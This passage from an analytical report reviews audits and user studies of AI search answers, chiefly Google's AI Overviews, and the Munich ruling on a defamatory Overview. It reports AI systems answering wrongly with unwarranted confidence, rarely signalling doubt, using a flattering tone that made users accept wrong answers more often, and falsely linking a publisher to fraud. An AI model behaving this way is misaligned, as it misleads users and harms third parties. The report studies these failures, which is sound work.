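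If a search produced no Overview, Oumi's software waited a minute and tried again, several times if necessary. It also discarded Overviews when it couldn't locate all the cited passages. The 91% therefore covers only answers that Google showed and Oumi could check. It doesn't measure how often Google withheld an answer. A query that produced an Overview only on the third attempt also counts the same as one that always produces one.

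Neither Oumi nor the Times gives the number of Overviews left after these exclusions. The Times mentions 5,380 cited sources, little more than one for each of the 4,326 questions, while Xu and colleagues found a median of eight per Overview. Unless the Times's count leaves out repeat citations, Oumi may have assessed far fewer than 4,326 Overviews.

Many of the errors were ordinary wrong answers (AD−). One Overview said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987 instead of 1986, citing a Wikipedia page that gave both years. Another misread a tourism website and gave the Neuse as the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, instead of the Little River, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

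The Yo-Yo Ma case is harder to classify. Asked when Ma had entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the Overview linked to the organisation's website, which lists him, but stated that there was no record of his induction. This is a missed answer (AN) because it omits the year, but it also gives the user false information. Similarly, outside the test, a data analyst in Toronto asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died and read that there were no credible reports of his death, directly above a news story about it. Showing no Overview can't mislead users in this way. Oumi classifies Overviews only as correct or not correct, so its 9% may include some replies of this kind.

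### Google's objections

Google's main objections were that SimpleQA contains wrong answers, that Oumi used one AI system to grade another, and that the questions don't resemble real searches.

Because some of SimpleQA's reference answers are wrong, Google prefers SimpleQA Verified, its own corrected set of about a quarter of the questions. Oumi replied that each Gemini model's scores on the two versions are within about 3% of each other. That difference is small for an overall score, but it is about a third of a 9% error rate. If wrong labels accounted for three percentage points, the real error rate would be 6%.

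Oumi points out that grading with AI judges is standard practice, including at Google, and that people checked a small sample. The only check it describes in detail covers 25 accurate Overviews, on which its support checker had no false positives and about 3% false negatives. This gives little evidence of how often the other judge, which graded correctness, was right. Oumi also identifies that judge inconsistently, as GPT-5 in one place and GPT-4 in another.

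The most serious objection is that SimpleQA questions differ from real searches. OpenAI selected questions that at least one of its older models had failed to answer correctly, so they are harder than most things people look up. Sap called this criticism "somewhat valid". But Overviews may not do better on everyday searches, because these include ambiguous and unanswerable queries, which SimpleQA leaves out and which models with search tools handled badly in the earlier experiments.

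Google has published a test in which Gemini 3, apparently without search, gave incorrect information 28% of the time. The company says Overviews are more accurate. David Bader of the New Jersey Institute of Technology complained to Ortiz that Google has released no comprehensive, independently verified accuracy figures for Overviews.

### Why 9% of all searches is the wrong calculation

The Times combined the 9% error rate with Google's five trillion searches a year and arrived at tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. A sound estimate would need three numbers:

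wrong Overviews = searches × share that show an Overview × share of those that are wrong.

The Times calculation leaves out the share of searches that show an Overview, so it in effect assumes that every search does. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, assumed 50% instead and got about 616 million errors a day.

| Share of searches with an Overview | Wrong Overviews per hour, if 9% are wrong |
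|---|---|
| 100%, as in the Times calculation | 51 million |
| 50%, Chandler's assumption | 26 million |
| 13.7%, the rate for trending queries | 7 million |

The bottom row isn't a reliable estimate either. The only published inputs come from trending queries and, for the 9%, a separate set of unusually hard questions. Neither set represents what people search for. The total could well be in the millions, but if 3% rather than 9% of ordinary Overviews were wrong, the same calculation would give 2.3 million an hour.

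### Tools that rarely declined

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, recorded null answers as well as wrong ones. The month before, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They marked each of the 1,600 responses by hand, according to whether the article, publisher and address were right, wrong or missing. More than 60% of the responses were incorrect, with rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

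An ordinary Google search for each excerpt returned the original article in the first three results, so the answers were on the web. But some publishers had blocked the tools' crawlers, and for their articles a null answer could have been the right response. The headline totals combine blocked and unblocked articles.

Seven of the eight tools, all except Microsoft's Copilot, were more likely to give an incorrect answer than to acknowledge that they couldn't answer. ChatGPT answered every query, according to TechSpot.

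| | ChatGPT | Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 0 | 104 |
| Answered | 200 | 96 |
| Completely wrong | about 114 | 66 |
| Completely wrong, as a share of answers | 57% | 69% |

Copilot's users saw fewer completely wrong answers because it answered fewer queries. But the answers it did give were less reliable than ChatGPT's, so it wasn't declining the queries it was most likely to get wrong. Part of the problem may have been how the companies chose which queries to decline. Gemini, for instance, declined queries that looked political even when the publisher allowed its crawler.

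ChatGPT rarely signalled doubt. It misidentified 134 articles in whole or in part, but only 15 of its 200 responses expressed a lack of confidence. In an earlier Tow Center test, also published in the Columbia Journalism Review, it gave 153 partly or completely wrong responses and indicated only seven times that it couldn't answer. Newer models have replaced all of these systems, and the task was unusual, so the error rates are mainly of historical interest.

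### Fewer refusals, more false claims?

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, has tested leading chatbots on false news stories since 2024. For each audit in its *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts choose ten false claims and write three prompts about each: a neutral question, a question that assumes the claim is true, and a request written as if by a propagandist who wants help spreading it. The analysts grade each response as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation.

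NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compared chatbot responses from August 2024 and August 2025. The share containing misinformation rose from 18% to 35%, while the share of non-responses fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard attributed both changes to web search, which led chatbots to answer questions they used to decline and exposed them to unreliable pages.

Other audits in the series make the trend less clear. MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation* gives the figures for the first audit, and NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives those for July 2025. The last column excludes non-responses and shows misinformation as a share of the remaining responses.

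| Audit | Misinformation | Non-response | Debunk | Misinformation when the chatbot responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First audit, 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

Non-responses fell sharply and fairly steadily, but the misinformation rate fluctuated, rising by 15 points between July and August 2025 alone. Each NewsGuard audit uses only ten claims, so a few that fool many chatbots can shift the result. Comparing August 2024 with July 2025 would have shown hardly any change in misinformation. By January 2026 the rate was just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

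Even between the two Augusts, the refusals didn't all turn into misinformation, since debunks rose by 14 points and misinformation by 17. Whether that is progress depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. NewsGuard's broader "fail rate" counts non-responses and false claims equally, and it fell from 49% to 35%, an improvement that NewsGuard (2025) noted in its press release.

These rates don't transfer directly to ordinary searching, since a third of the prompts are written as if by a propagandist. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends such prompts as reflecting real use, and some people surely do use chatbots this way, but a person who asks for propaganda and receives it hasn't been misled.

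### Questions with a false premise

Before AI Overviews, Google's featured snippets sometimes answered questions with false premises. A search for "when did snoopy assassinate Abraham Lincoln" used to produce a snippet with the correct date of Lincoln's assassination, which appeared to confirm that Snoopy was the assassin. In 2022 Google announced that it had trained its systems to detect such questions better and now showed 40% fewer snippets for them. The announcement doesn't include the starting rate, so the number that remained is unknown. It also doesn't include how many useful snippets were lost.

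NPR and NewsGuard ran a broader test in July 2026. They took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, and the leading question was why Ukraine had bombed it. They put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and four search engines.

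Google showed an AI Overview for 27 of the 30 political queries. Bing showed an AI summary for fewer than half, and DuckDuckGo fell between the two. In the study by Xu and colleagues, political topics were among the least likely to trigger an Overview, but the 30 queries here were all full questions. Whether Google answers may therefore depend more on phrasing than on topic.

NPR counted a response as a debunk only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. It called responses that did only some of these muddled. The chatbots debunked about three quarters of the stories. Google's Overviews also debunked most of them, but Bing's summaries failed to debunk most. Every chatbot and Google's Overview corrected the premise about the monastery.

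The Decoder had criticised the Oumi test for not showing whether people would do better with ordinary search results. NPR made that comparison. A page of links failed if its only relevant results repeated a false story uncritically, and an AI answer failed if it didn't challenge the story at all. Chatbots failed less often than pages of links, but the three search engines' AI summaries, taken together, failed more often. A page of links passes fairly easily, though, because one good result is enough, even if the user never opens it.

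Google replied that the queries were rare and that many of the "failed" responses contained useful context and links. It had already updated some of those responses. Bing no longer produces an AI summary for the queries it failed, so some bad answers became null answers because of the audit. Repeating the test with the same questions will therefore make the products look better than they are.

Journalist Thomas Germain, of the BBC podcast "The Interface", also created a data void on purpose. He published a blog post that ranked him first among tech journalists at eating hot dogs and cited a championship that doesn't exist. A day later, Google listed him first when he searched for the best hot-dog-eating tech journalists. Google called most such examples unrealistic searches, which is probably true of this one, but its stated policy is to limit Overviews on this kind of query.

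Over five months, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, listed 39 major errors that chatbots made about claims and images circulating online. For example, ChatGPT, Grok and two versions of Gemini described an AI-generated picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real. Both Gemini versions still did so after Full Fact had written about the picture. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked in total, so the error rate can't be calculated. It also tested the models through developers' interfaces, and the public apps may behave differently.

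### Which outcomes can each audit measure?

None of these audits separates all five outcomes. The table shows which category each outcome would appear in. Where a row repeats a category, the published totals combine those outcomes. A reply that corrects a false premise counts as a correct null (UN) because it does not give the answer the question asked for.

| Audit | AD+ | AD− | AN | UD | UN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
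| Xu and colleagues | Overview shown | Overview shown | no Overview | Overview shown | no Overview |
| Oumi | correct | not correct | search retried, or not correct | not tested | not tested |
| Tow Center | correct | incorrect | declined | incorrect | declined |
| NewsGuard | debunk | misinformation | non-response | misinformation | debunk or non-response |
| NPR, AI summaries | debunk | muddled or failed | no summary | muddled or failed | debunk or no summary |
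| Full Fact | not counted | listed errors | not counted | listed errors | not counted |

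## Do users notice wrong answers, and what do such answers cost them?

Su and colleagues place all the risk to users in two outcomes, wrong answers (AD−) and answers to unanswerable queries (UD). For either to do harm, the user has to miss the error, believe the answer and act on it, and the action has to harm someone. Controlled experiments cover the first two steps fairly well and the third to a limited extent. The only evidence for the last step comes from individual cases.

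### Spotting an error

For *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (2024), Łajewska, Balog and colleagues paid 96 crowdworkers to rate ten answers each, one per question. One question was where to combine hiking with visits to wineries famous for Malbec. Some workers saw a correct answer recommending Mendoza in Argentina, while others saw an incorrect one recommending Penedès in Catalonia, where nobody produces Malbec. Half of the correct answers had a valid source link, half of the incorrect ones had a link that didn't support the text, and the rest had no link.

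The workers gave mostly 3s and 4s on a four-point scale. Neither the factual errors nor the links had a detectable effect on their confidence in the answers (p = 0.24 and p = 0.76) or on their satisfaction (p = 0.31 and p = 0.39). According to the paper's text, the errors also had no significant effect on ratings of factual correctness, but the results table gives p = 0.014, which would be significant, though the effect size is negligible.

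Workers also had to explain each satisfaction rating in a comment. About 240 of the 960 answers came with an invalid source, but only 11 comments mentioned one.

A companion study with 27 workers found that people were better at noticing one-sided answers, such as an account of Richard Nixon's legacy that covered only the damage from Watergate. This makes sense, because a reader can often tell from the text alone that it gives one point of view, whereas catching the Malbec error requires knowing something about Spanish wine or looking it up.

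The workers had no personal interest in the answers, and the study used ten questions, with results that varied a good deal from one to another. On the other hand, Łajewska and colleagues planted errors that they considered easy to detect, and they expect real errors to be harder. They present the study as one about answerability, but they chose questions that at least one of the top five passages could help to answer. The planted errors are therefore closer to AD− than to UD by the 2019 definitions.

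### Links that add trust

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, with 4,927 participants representative of US adults. Each participant saw results for questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccine schedules, with text taken from Google's AI Overviews. The researchers kept the text the same and changed what surrounded it. They asked participants how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each result was, and combined the answers into a trust score.

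Adding reference links raised trust, and broken, irrelevant or invented links raised it as much as valid ones. In separate analyses of the nine topics, the effect of links was significant for only three (inflation, police oversight and jobs replaced by AI), and not for vaccines or healthcare.

Participants trusted the same text slightly less when they believed AI had written it. This finding is less robust than the one about links, because it was the only result whose significance changed when Li and Aral reran the analysis with a different statistical test.

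Highlighting passages in orange where the model was uncertain lowered participants' trust. Trust also fell, but by less, among participants who saw confident passages highlighted in green as well. The warnings worked, but a user who becomes warier of everything will also reject some correct answers.

The experiment measured trust in the presentation and didn't vary whether the text was true, so it can't show how many people would believe a false AI Overview. It does show that a link can make an answer more convincing without supporting it. This matters because Oumi found that the cited text didn't fully support more than half of Google's correct AI Overviews. In the experiment, participants who trusted the AI results more also clicked more, but spent less time on each task.

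### When people can check

A user who doubts an answer can look elsewhere, which might remove most of the danger. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested this with 199 people, who each answered six multiple-choice questions. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question and was right for three of the six. Participants could ask the chatbot further questions, press a button to search Google or use any other site. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

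Whether participants checked answers was mostly a matter of habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots in general checked less. Whether the chatbot was wrong made no detectable difference to whether a participant opened a website (p = 0.92).

Participants caught some errors, since they agreed with the chatbot more often when it was right. But their own accuracy still depended heavily on the chatbot's. In the paper's statistical model, the odds that their final answer was correct were nearly eight times higher when the chatbot's answer was correct.

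Opening more ordinary websites didn't predict better accuracy. The researchers chose questions on which web pages conflict, and they think many participants stopped at the first page that agreed with the chatbot. People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate overall, but they weren't more accurate on the questions where they used those tools more. The kind of person who seeks a second AI opinion may therefore be more accurate anyway.

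Tone also had an effect. Half of the participants had a chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Their odds of agreeing with its wrong answers were roughly twice those of participants with a neutral chatbot (p = 0.03). Only seven people mentioned tone when explaining how they had decided what to trust.

All of these participants had agreed to install tracking software, and most people who started the survey left at that step, so the participants may have been either more careful or less careful than most people.

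Yazan and colleagues built on an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024), in which 404 people answered medical questions. That experiment varied how an AI expressed uncertainty, and participants could also search the web. Searching reduced blind agreement with the AI and improved accuracy. But people with access to the AI checked less and were less accurate overall than those without it, so being able to search didn't make up for the AI's wrong answers.

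### From belief to action

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tests this claim in five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as what vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, and could always decline to answer.

The researchers chose the questions so that the AI would be wrong. Few web pages mention the details needed to answer them, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always made up an answer. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered the same questions correctly, though all three failed on Monica's vehicle. The study therefore measures how people respond to wrong advice, but not how often AI gives it.

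In one experiment, access to the AI reduced "I don't know" responses from 44% to 3%. In the three experiments that also scored correctness, participants with no money at stake were right 27.5% of the time without AI and 9.2% with it. Only one experiment measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. Among its participants with no money at stake, average confidence rose from 29.6 without AI to 75.9 with it.

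Most worryingly, the people with AI were right only 10% of the time, yet their average confidence was 76. Those without AI had a realistic view of their own knowledge, with an average confidence of about 30 and 28% of their responses correct. The people with AI had lost the doubt that might have led them to check.

The fifth experiment is the most relevant to AI Overviews because the advice appeared automatically instead of on request. In the paid groups, participants were to gain 10 cents for each correct answer, lose 10 cents for each wrong one and receive nothing for "I don't know". The last two columns are calculated from the published averages.

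| Group | "I don't know" | Correct | Wrong | Result over six questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, unpaid | 35% | 27% | 38% | |
| AI shown, unpaid | 1% | 7% | 92% | |
| No AI, paid | 39% | 27% | 34% | −4 cents |
| AI shown, paid | 7% | 14% | 79% | −39 cents |

Wrong advice cost the average paid participant about 35 cents. This harm is very small, but it is one of the few that can be traced in an experiment from a wrong answer on the screen to a loss for the person who relied on it.

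In the unpaid groups, the share of correct answers fell from 27% to 7%, so the advice must also have led some participants to give up answers they would otherwise have got right.

Paying participants helped somewhat. When the advice was optional, paid participants asked for it less often, and in all three experiments with payments, they gave more correct answers with AI than unpaid participants did. But even paid participants said "I don't know" far less often with AI than without it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to say "I don't know". None of the three experiments supported this, because payment made a similar, small difference with and without AI.

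The payment rule has the same break-even point as a penalty of 1 in the earlier scoring rules, so answering raises expected pay only when the chance of being right exceeds 50%. In the experiment that measured confidence, paid participants with AI had an average confidence of 73.5. Answering would seem worthwhile at that level, but only 17% of their responses were correct. Stronger incentives might not help people who don't realize their answer is wrong.

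Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants couldn't have been delegating sensibly, because the AI was nearly always wrong. That is clear in hindsight, but the participants had little way of knowing how often the AI was wrong. If the AI tools they use at home are usually right, following one on an obscure film question is a reasonable habit, even though it worked badly in this experiment. The researchers accept that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers would decline as much with an AI that is usually right.

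In related experiments at the Wharton School, Shaw and Nave (2026) varied the AI's accuracy without telling participants. According to Marcoccia and colleagues' summary, people who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident. Shaw and Nave call this effect "cognitive surrender", and neither payment nor time pressure removed it. The experiments didn't measure how often people declined to answer, so the two projects complement each other.

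These experiments all relied on answers that people typed into a survey, and none tracked the decisions participants later made about their health, money or vote. There is therefore good evidence that people act on what they believe when the questions are low-stakes, but this is largely untested for serious ones.

### Is UD worse than AD−?

In theory, wrong answers should be harder to notice when nobody has published a correct one. A user who checks a wrong answer to an answerable query may find the right one, but here there is no correct page to find. For example, a user who is given the coordinates of the Richat Structure as the location of Atlantis will find plenty of pages about the structure, and these may seem to confirm the answer. The over-searching experiment found that few retrieved passages indicated that anything was wrong with the question.

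Checking can make people's judgments worse. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues (2024) in which searching online made people 18–22% more likely to rate a false or misleading news article as true. The participants were judging news articles rather than AI answers, but they also had to find a reliable page on a dubious claim.

The argument is strongest when the information isn't on the web or nobody knows it. It is weaker for some other kinds of unanswerable query. If a question rests on a false premise, a page with the correct fact may be easy to find. For example, any article about tigers will mention that they have cubs. If a query is underspecified, the user already knows the missing detail and may notice at once that the answer is about, say, the wrong country.

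The direct evidence comes from only one of the six questions that Yazan and colleagues used. It asked which global investment firm had committed a $5 billion fund to India in 2025. No firm had, so the correct option was "None", and the chatbot's wrong answer was BlackRock. The other five questions had ordinary answers.

| | India fund question | The other five questions |
|---|---|---|
| Opened no web page | 37.7% | 36.2–38.2% |
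| Opened no page and sent the chatbot no message | 31.1% | 27.1–29.1% |
| Average confidence in own answer, out of 10 | 7.0 | 7.5–8.0 |
| Thought it a hard question for the chatbot, out of 7 | 4.0 | 3.1–3.4 |

Participants were a little more suspicious of the false-premise question, but they checked it about as often as the others. The figures combine cases where the chatbot was right with cases where it was wrong, and the researchers didn't test the differences. The multiple-choice format also made the task easier than a real search, because "None" was among the options, a hint that someone asking the same question on Google wouldn't get.

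One false-premise question is not enough evidence to tell whether UD is harder to detect than AD−, and no experiment seems to have compared them directly. For now, it is reasonable to assume that both are equally easy to believe, and to suspect that some kinds of UD are harder to correct afterwards.

### Imperfect answers that still help

Some answers are useful even though a strict grader would mark them wrong. In *Beyond Accurate Answers*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied a question-answering system on the internal search site of a large technology company. The system copied answers from company documents and displayed them above the search results. They examined 600 query-answer pairs from 2021 and interviewed five users.

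They sorted the answers into eight types. Only two, "perfect" and "irrelevant", match the usual idea of correct and incorrect. They call the other six contingency answers, because their value depends on something other than the text.

| Query | Answer shown | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| can i bring dogs to [an office building] | no dogs are permitted | The source is a five-year-old newsletter |
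| preferred browsers | Chrome | It applies to one product |
| self review | a definition of a self review | The user may want to know how to write one |
| an error message | text that doesn't solve the problem | The source page is about the same error |

The interviews suggested that contingency answers still improved the search by pointing people towards a useful document, which the paper calls giving an "information scent". Only 48% of the answers came from documents already in the top ten results, so the rest added something new. Zhou and colleagues argue that treating such queries as unanswerable and showing nothing would waste an opportunity.

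This is a fair objection to the claim that every AD− and UD carries risk, but it depends on the setting. Developers made about 80% of the queries, and the answers were extracts from documents that users could open. Users have no document to open when a smart speaker reads out a contingency answer, and in practice readers who never click through from an Overview don't see one either. Five interviews are also too few to say much about user experience, and clicks are an uncertain measure of usefulness, since irrelevant answers made up 49.5% of the sample without clicks and still 36.5% of the sample with clicks.

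The dog example also points to the opposite risk. If the recorded answer were "no dogs are permitted", the system would get full marks for an AD+. Yet the policy could have changed in the five years since the newsletter, so an employee who trusted the answer might needlessly leave a dog at home, even though the answer matched both its source and its label.

### How much harm?

The harm to expect from a type of query is its frequency multiplied by the cost each time, with the chain in between:

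expected harm = searches × chance of a bad answer × chance that the user believes it and acts on it × cost of acting on it.

Suppose people ask a search engine a question about a film 10,000 times and a question about the dose of a medicine 100 times. It answers both wrongly 10% of the time, and half of the people who see a wrong answer act on it. Then 500 people act on a wrong answer about the film and five act on a wrong answer about the dose. If taking the wrong dose is more than 100 times as bad as being wrong about a film, wrong answers to the rarer question do more harm in total.

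An error rate that counts every mistake equally doesn't show how much harm the mistakes do. System A gave 180 bad answers and the more cautious System B gave 50. Suppose one of A's bad answers and five of B's were about doses, and a wrong dose counts as 100 units of harm and any other mistake as one. A's total would then be 279 and B's 545, even though B made fewer mistakes. If a wrong answer does 99 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the break-even rule requires 99% confidence before answering.

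Wrong answers are likely to do the most harm when they are about health, and Google often shows AI answers to health questions. Li and Aral ran 11,372 queries from existing datasets in seven countries, and 51% of the health queries returned an AI answer, compared with 5% of shopping queries and 1% of queries mentioning Covid. Their sample doesn't represent real traffic, and Xu and colleagues found about half that health rate for trending health searches. In both studies, though, health queries returned AI answers much more often than queries in some other categories.

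The Overview about eating rocks is the best-known health case, but it is probably a poor guide to the danger. Following the advice would have been harmful, but almost nobody had asked the question, and most people who read the answer would have recognised it as nonsense. The expected harm under the formula was therefore small.

A less absurd mistake could be much worse. In a test by Wen and colleagues, an incomplete question about bleeding after a tonsillectomy produced a report on coughing up blood. The report covered the right drug and a real medical problem, so a worried reader could easily take it as relevant. No patient relied on it, and neither case is a documented injury. Without data on what people do after reading health answers, nobody can reliably estimate the last factor in the formula.

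### The Munich ruling

A wrong answer can harm someone other than the person who reads it. In January 2026, a Google search for the name of a German publishing business together with "Betrugsmasche" (scam) produced an Overview that linked the business to fraud, with claims that it lured customers into subscription traps, demanded payment twice and changed its name to avoid being identified. According to the publishers, Google's system had mixed them up with unrelated companies described in the source it cited.

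The publishing house and a subsidiary sought an interim injunction against Google, and on 28 May Munich Regional Court I (2026) granted most of it. Google must not repeat the claims, and each violation could bring a fine of up to €250,000. The court awarded no damages.

Google argued that it was only displaying information from other websites, and pointed to reviews and forums where customers had complained about the publishers. German law generally holds a search engine liable for what it links to only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. The court decided that an Overview is different because it is Google's own content. Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the Overview built a new account from its sources and included claims that appeared in none of them. The court also reasoned that search engines should have some protection because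 the web would be unusable without them, but that people can manage without Overviews.

Google also argued that users should check the answers themselves, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). The court rejected this because an Overview reads as a complete answer and carries no visible warning that it may be unreliable. The experiments support the court's view. Nearly a third of participants in the study by Yazan and colleagues never opened an ordinary website, although a search button was visible.

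By this report's definitions, the Overview was probably a UD, because the query assumed a scam that the court found no basis for. Someone could also read the query as asking whether the business was fraudulent, which would make it answerable and the Overview an AD−. The damage to the publisher's reputation is the same either way. Later Overviews for the query warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company with a similar context, and a system should correct a false premise in this way.

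The case also shows how autocomplete can make a harmful query more common. The court noted, and Google didn't dispute, that Google suggested the query when someone typed the company's name. A person who only wanted to buy a magazine could have ended up reading the accusation.

Correcting the error took some effort. The publishers complained by letter and e-mail on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

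The injunction establishes that an Overview can violate a company's rights, but it doesn't measure how many people believed the claims or how many sales the publishers lost. It also isn't final. According to Security Management, Google said in June that it would appeal and that the "overwhelming majority" of Overviews are accurate. Even if they are, that doesn't help a business that Google falsely links to fraud.

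## Is a null answer harmless?

Su and colleagues count a missed answer as an error but not as a risk, because the user's search experience may not change. Without an answer box, a user who asks who invented the telegraph still has the "ten blue links", the traditional list of results, and can find the answer by opening one of them.

Su and colleagues treat a null answer as harmless in their formula for risk. A wrong answer or an answer to an unanswerable query adds a loss of 1, and every other outcome adds 0, so a missed answer counts the same as a correct one. By this measure alone, a system that never answered would be perfect. To avoid this result, they also report coverage, the share of cases in which the system returns its answer.

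The argument that a null answer is harmless assumes that the ordinary results stay on the page and can replace the missing answer. It also depends on what the null answer is compared with. The user loses nothing compared with using a search engine that has no answer boxes, but does lose the time and effort that a correct answer would have saved.

### Removing every Overview

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested the argument on real searches. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer. Each installed a browser extension for two weeks in January or February 2026. The extension left the results page unchanged for 396 people, chosen at random. For another 374, it removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode.

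The first two groups made 70,132 searches, and Google produced an Overview for about 42% of them. The table covers only those searches.

| | Overview shown | Overview removed |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid clicks to other websites, per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches without any such click | 72% | 54% |

The Overviews therefore cut clicks by 38%. On searches where the extension had nothing to remove, the two groups clicked about equally often, so a difference in habits is unlikely to explain the drop. Agarwal and Sen have since revised the reduction to 39.8%. They also report that people who clicked spent as long on the websites whether or not Overviews were shown.

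At the end, both groups gave average ratings of 4.0 or 4.1 out of 5 for their satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information and the ease of finding it, with no meaningful difference between the groups. More than 95% of each group either hadn't noticed a change to the page or weren't sure. People who lost the Overviews used the links instead and were about as satisfied, much as Su and colleagues would predict.

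But the extension removed good and bad Overviews alike. If most were correct, most removals created missed answers and a few spared someone an error, and the survey can't separate the two. Nobody checked whether people found the right information either. In the Malbec winery experiment, people were about as satisfied with wrong answers as with right ones, so equal satisfaction here doesn't show that people got equally accurate information.

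People also can't be dissatisfied at not getting an answer they don't know about. The survey asked about two weeks of searching as a whole, so its results could easily hide a few frustrating searches. The participants were also on desktop computers, where opening and reading web pages is easier than on a phone.

The people sent to AI Mode were much less happy, with average ratings between 2.9 and 3.2. Many uninstalled the extension or found a way around it. Agarwal and Sen treat this part of the experiment as exploratory because the people who stayed were probably more tolerant. The low ratings suggest that users value the ordinary results page, though being forced to use an unfamiliar interface would annoy people anyway.

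### Clicks and seconds

Observational data show a similar pattern. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults throughout March 2025. People clicked on a search result in 15% of visits to pages without an Overview and 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked on a source cited in the Overview in only 1% of visits.

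People also ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for query wording and individual habits. Even so, Google may show Overviews mainly for queries that need fewer clicks, and the researchers don't claim that the Overviews caused the differences.

Clicks are a poor guide to whether someone found an answer. A person who leaves after reading an Overview may be satisfied or may have given up. A long visit to a website after an Overview is just as ambiguous, according to *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), because the Overview may have left the question unanswered or made the reader curious about something else.

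Time is easier to interpret. In *Providing Direct Answers in Search Results*, Wu, Sanderson and colleagues (2020) used an eye tracker to watch 30 people look for answers to 20 questions, such as "what can cause a rash?" One group saw ten links and no answer. A second group also saw an answer box, which was useful for half of the questions and useless for the rest. A third group saw five answers they could flick through.

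| | Links only | One useful answer | One useless answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per question | 104 seconds | 86 seconds | 89 seconds |
| Results opened | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Satisfaction, out of 5 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.4 |

Without a useful answer on the page, people took about 17 seconds longer and made slightly less than one extra click. The differences in satisfaction between these groups were not statistically significant. Only six people saw the pages without answers, so some of the gap in time may reflect how those six people search.

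The useless answers were on the right topic but didn't answer the question. Searches with them were also shorter than searches with links only, though the difference could be due to chance. People opened no web page in 5% of these searches, compared with under 2% when there was no answer box. Wu and colleagues suggest that users sometimes trusted the box too much. If so, some of the time a direct answer appears to save may be time the user should have spent reading.

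### When there are no links to fall back on

On a smart speaker, a null answer leaves the user with nothing to read. *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information* (Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues, 2018) reports what people do in this situation. The tests ran between December 2017 and February 2018 on assistants that are now badly out of date, so the error rates are only of historical interest. How people responded to failures may still be relevant.

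Fifty-four people read short medical scenarios, such as having a headache while taking a blood thinner, and asked an assistant about them in their own words. They had up to five minutes to decide what they would do, but they did not carry out the actions. An internist and a pharmacist then rated the worst harm that each stated action could cause.

| | Alexa, on a speaker | Google Assistant, on a speaker | Siri, on a tablet |
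|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 136 | 129 | 129 |
| Ended with no stated action | 125 (92%) | 72 (56%) | 29 (22%) |
| Ended with a potentially harmful action | 2 (1%) | 20 (16%) | 27 (21%) |
| Harmful share of stated actions | 2 of 11 | 20 of 57 | 27 of 100 |

Alexa failed most often and led to the fewest harmful actions, which seems to support Su and colleagues. But the two judges rated only the actions that participants stated, so anyone who gave up was assumed to be unharmed.

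For some of the tasks, a null answer is clearly not harmless. In one scenario, a friend at dinner has a puffy face and difficulty breathing, which are signs of a severe allergic reaction. Doing nothing could kill her. Participants stated no action in 73 of the 125 emergency tasks, although in real life many would presumably have called an ambulance.

Bickmore and colleagues also analysed how 44 of the potentially harmful actions came about. They used 13 categories, which the table combines into four.

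| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| The assistant gave incorrect or misleading information | 12 |
| The user asked a complete question and the assistant gave only part of the information | 7 |
| The assistant failed to help, and the user asked a less complete question or got no emergency advice | 5 |
| The user left something out or misunderstood | 20 |

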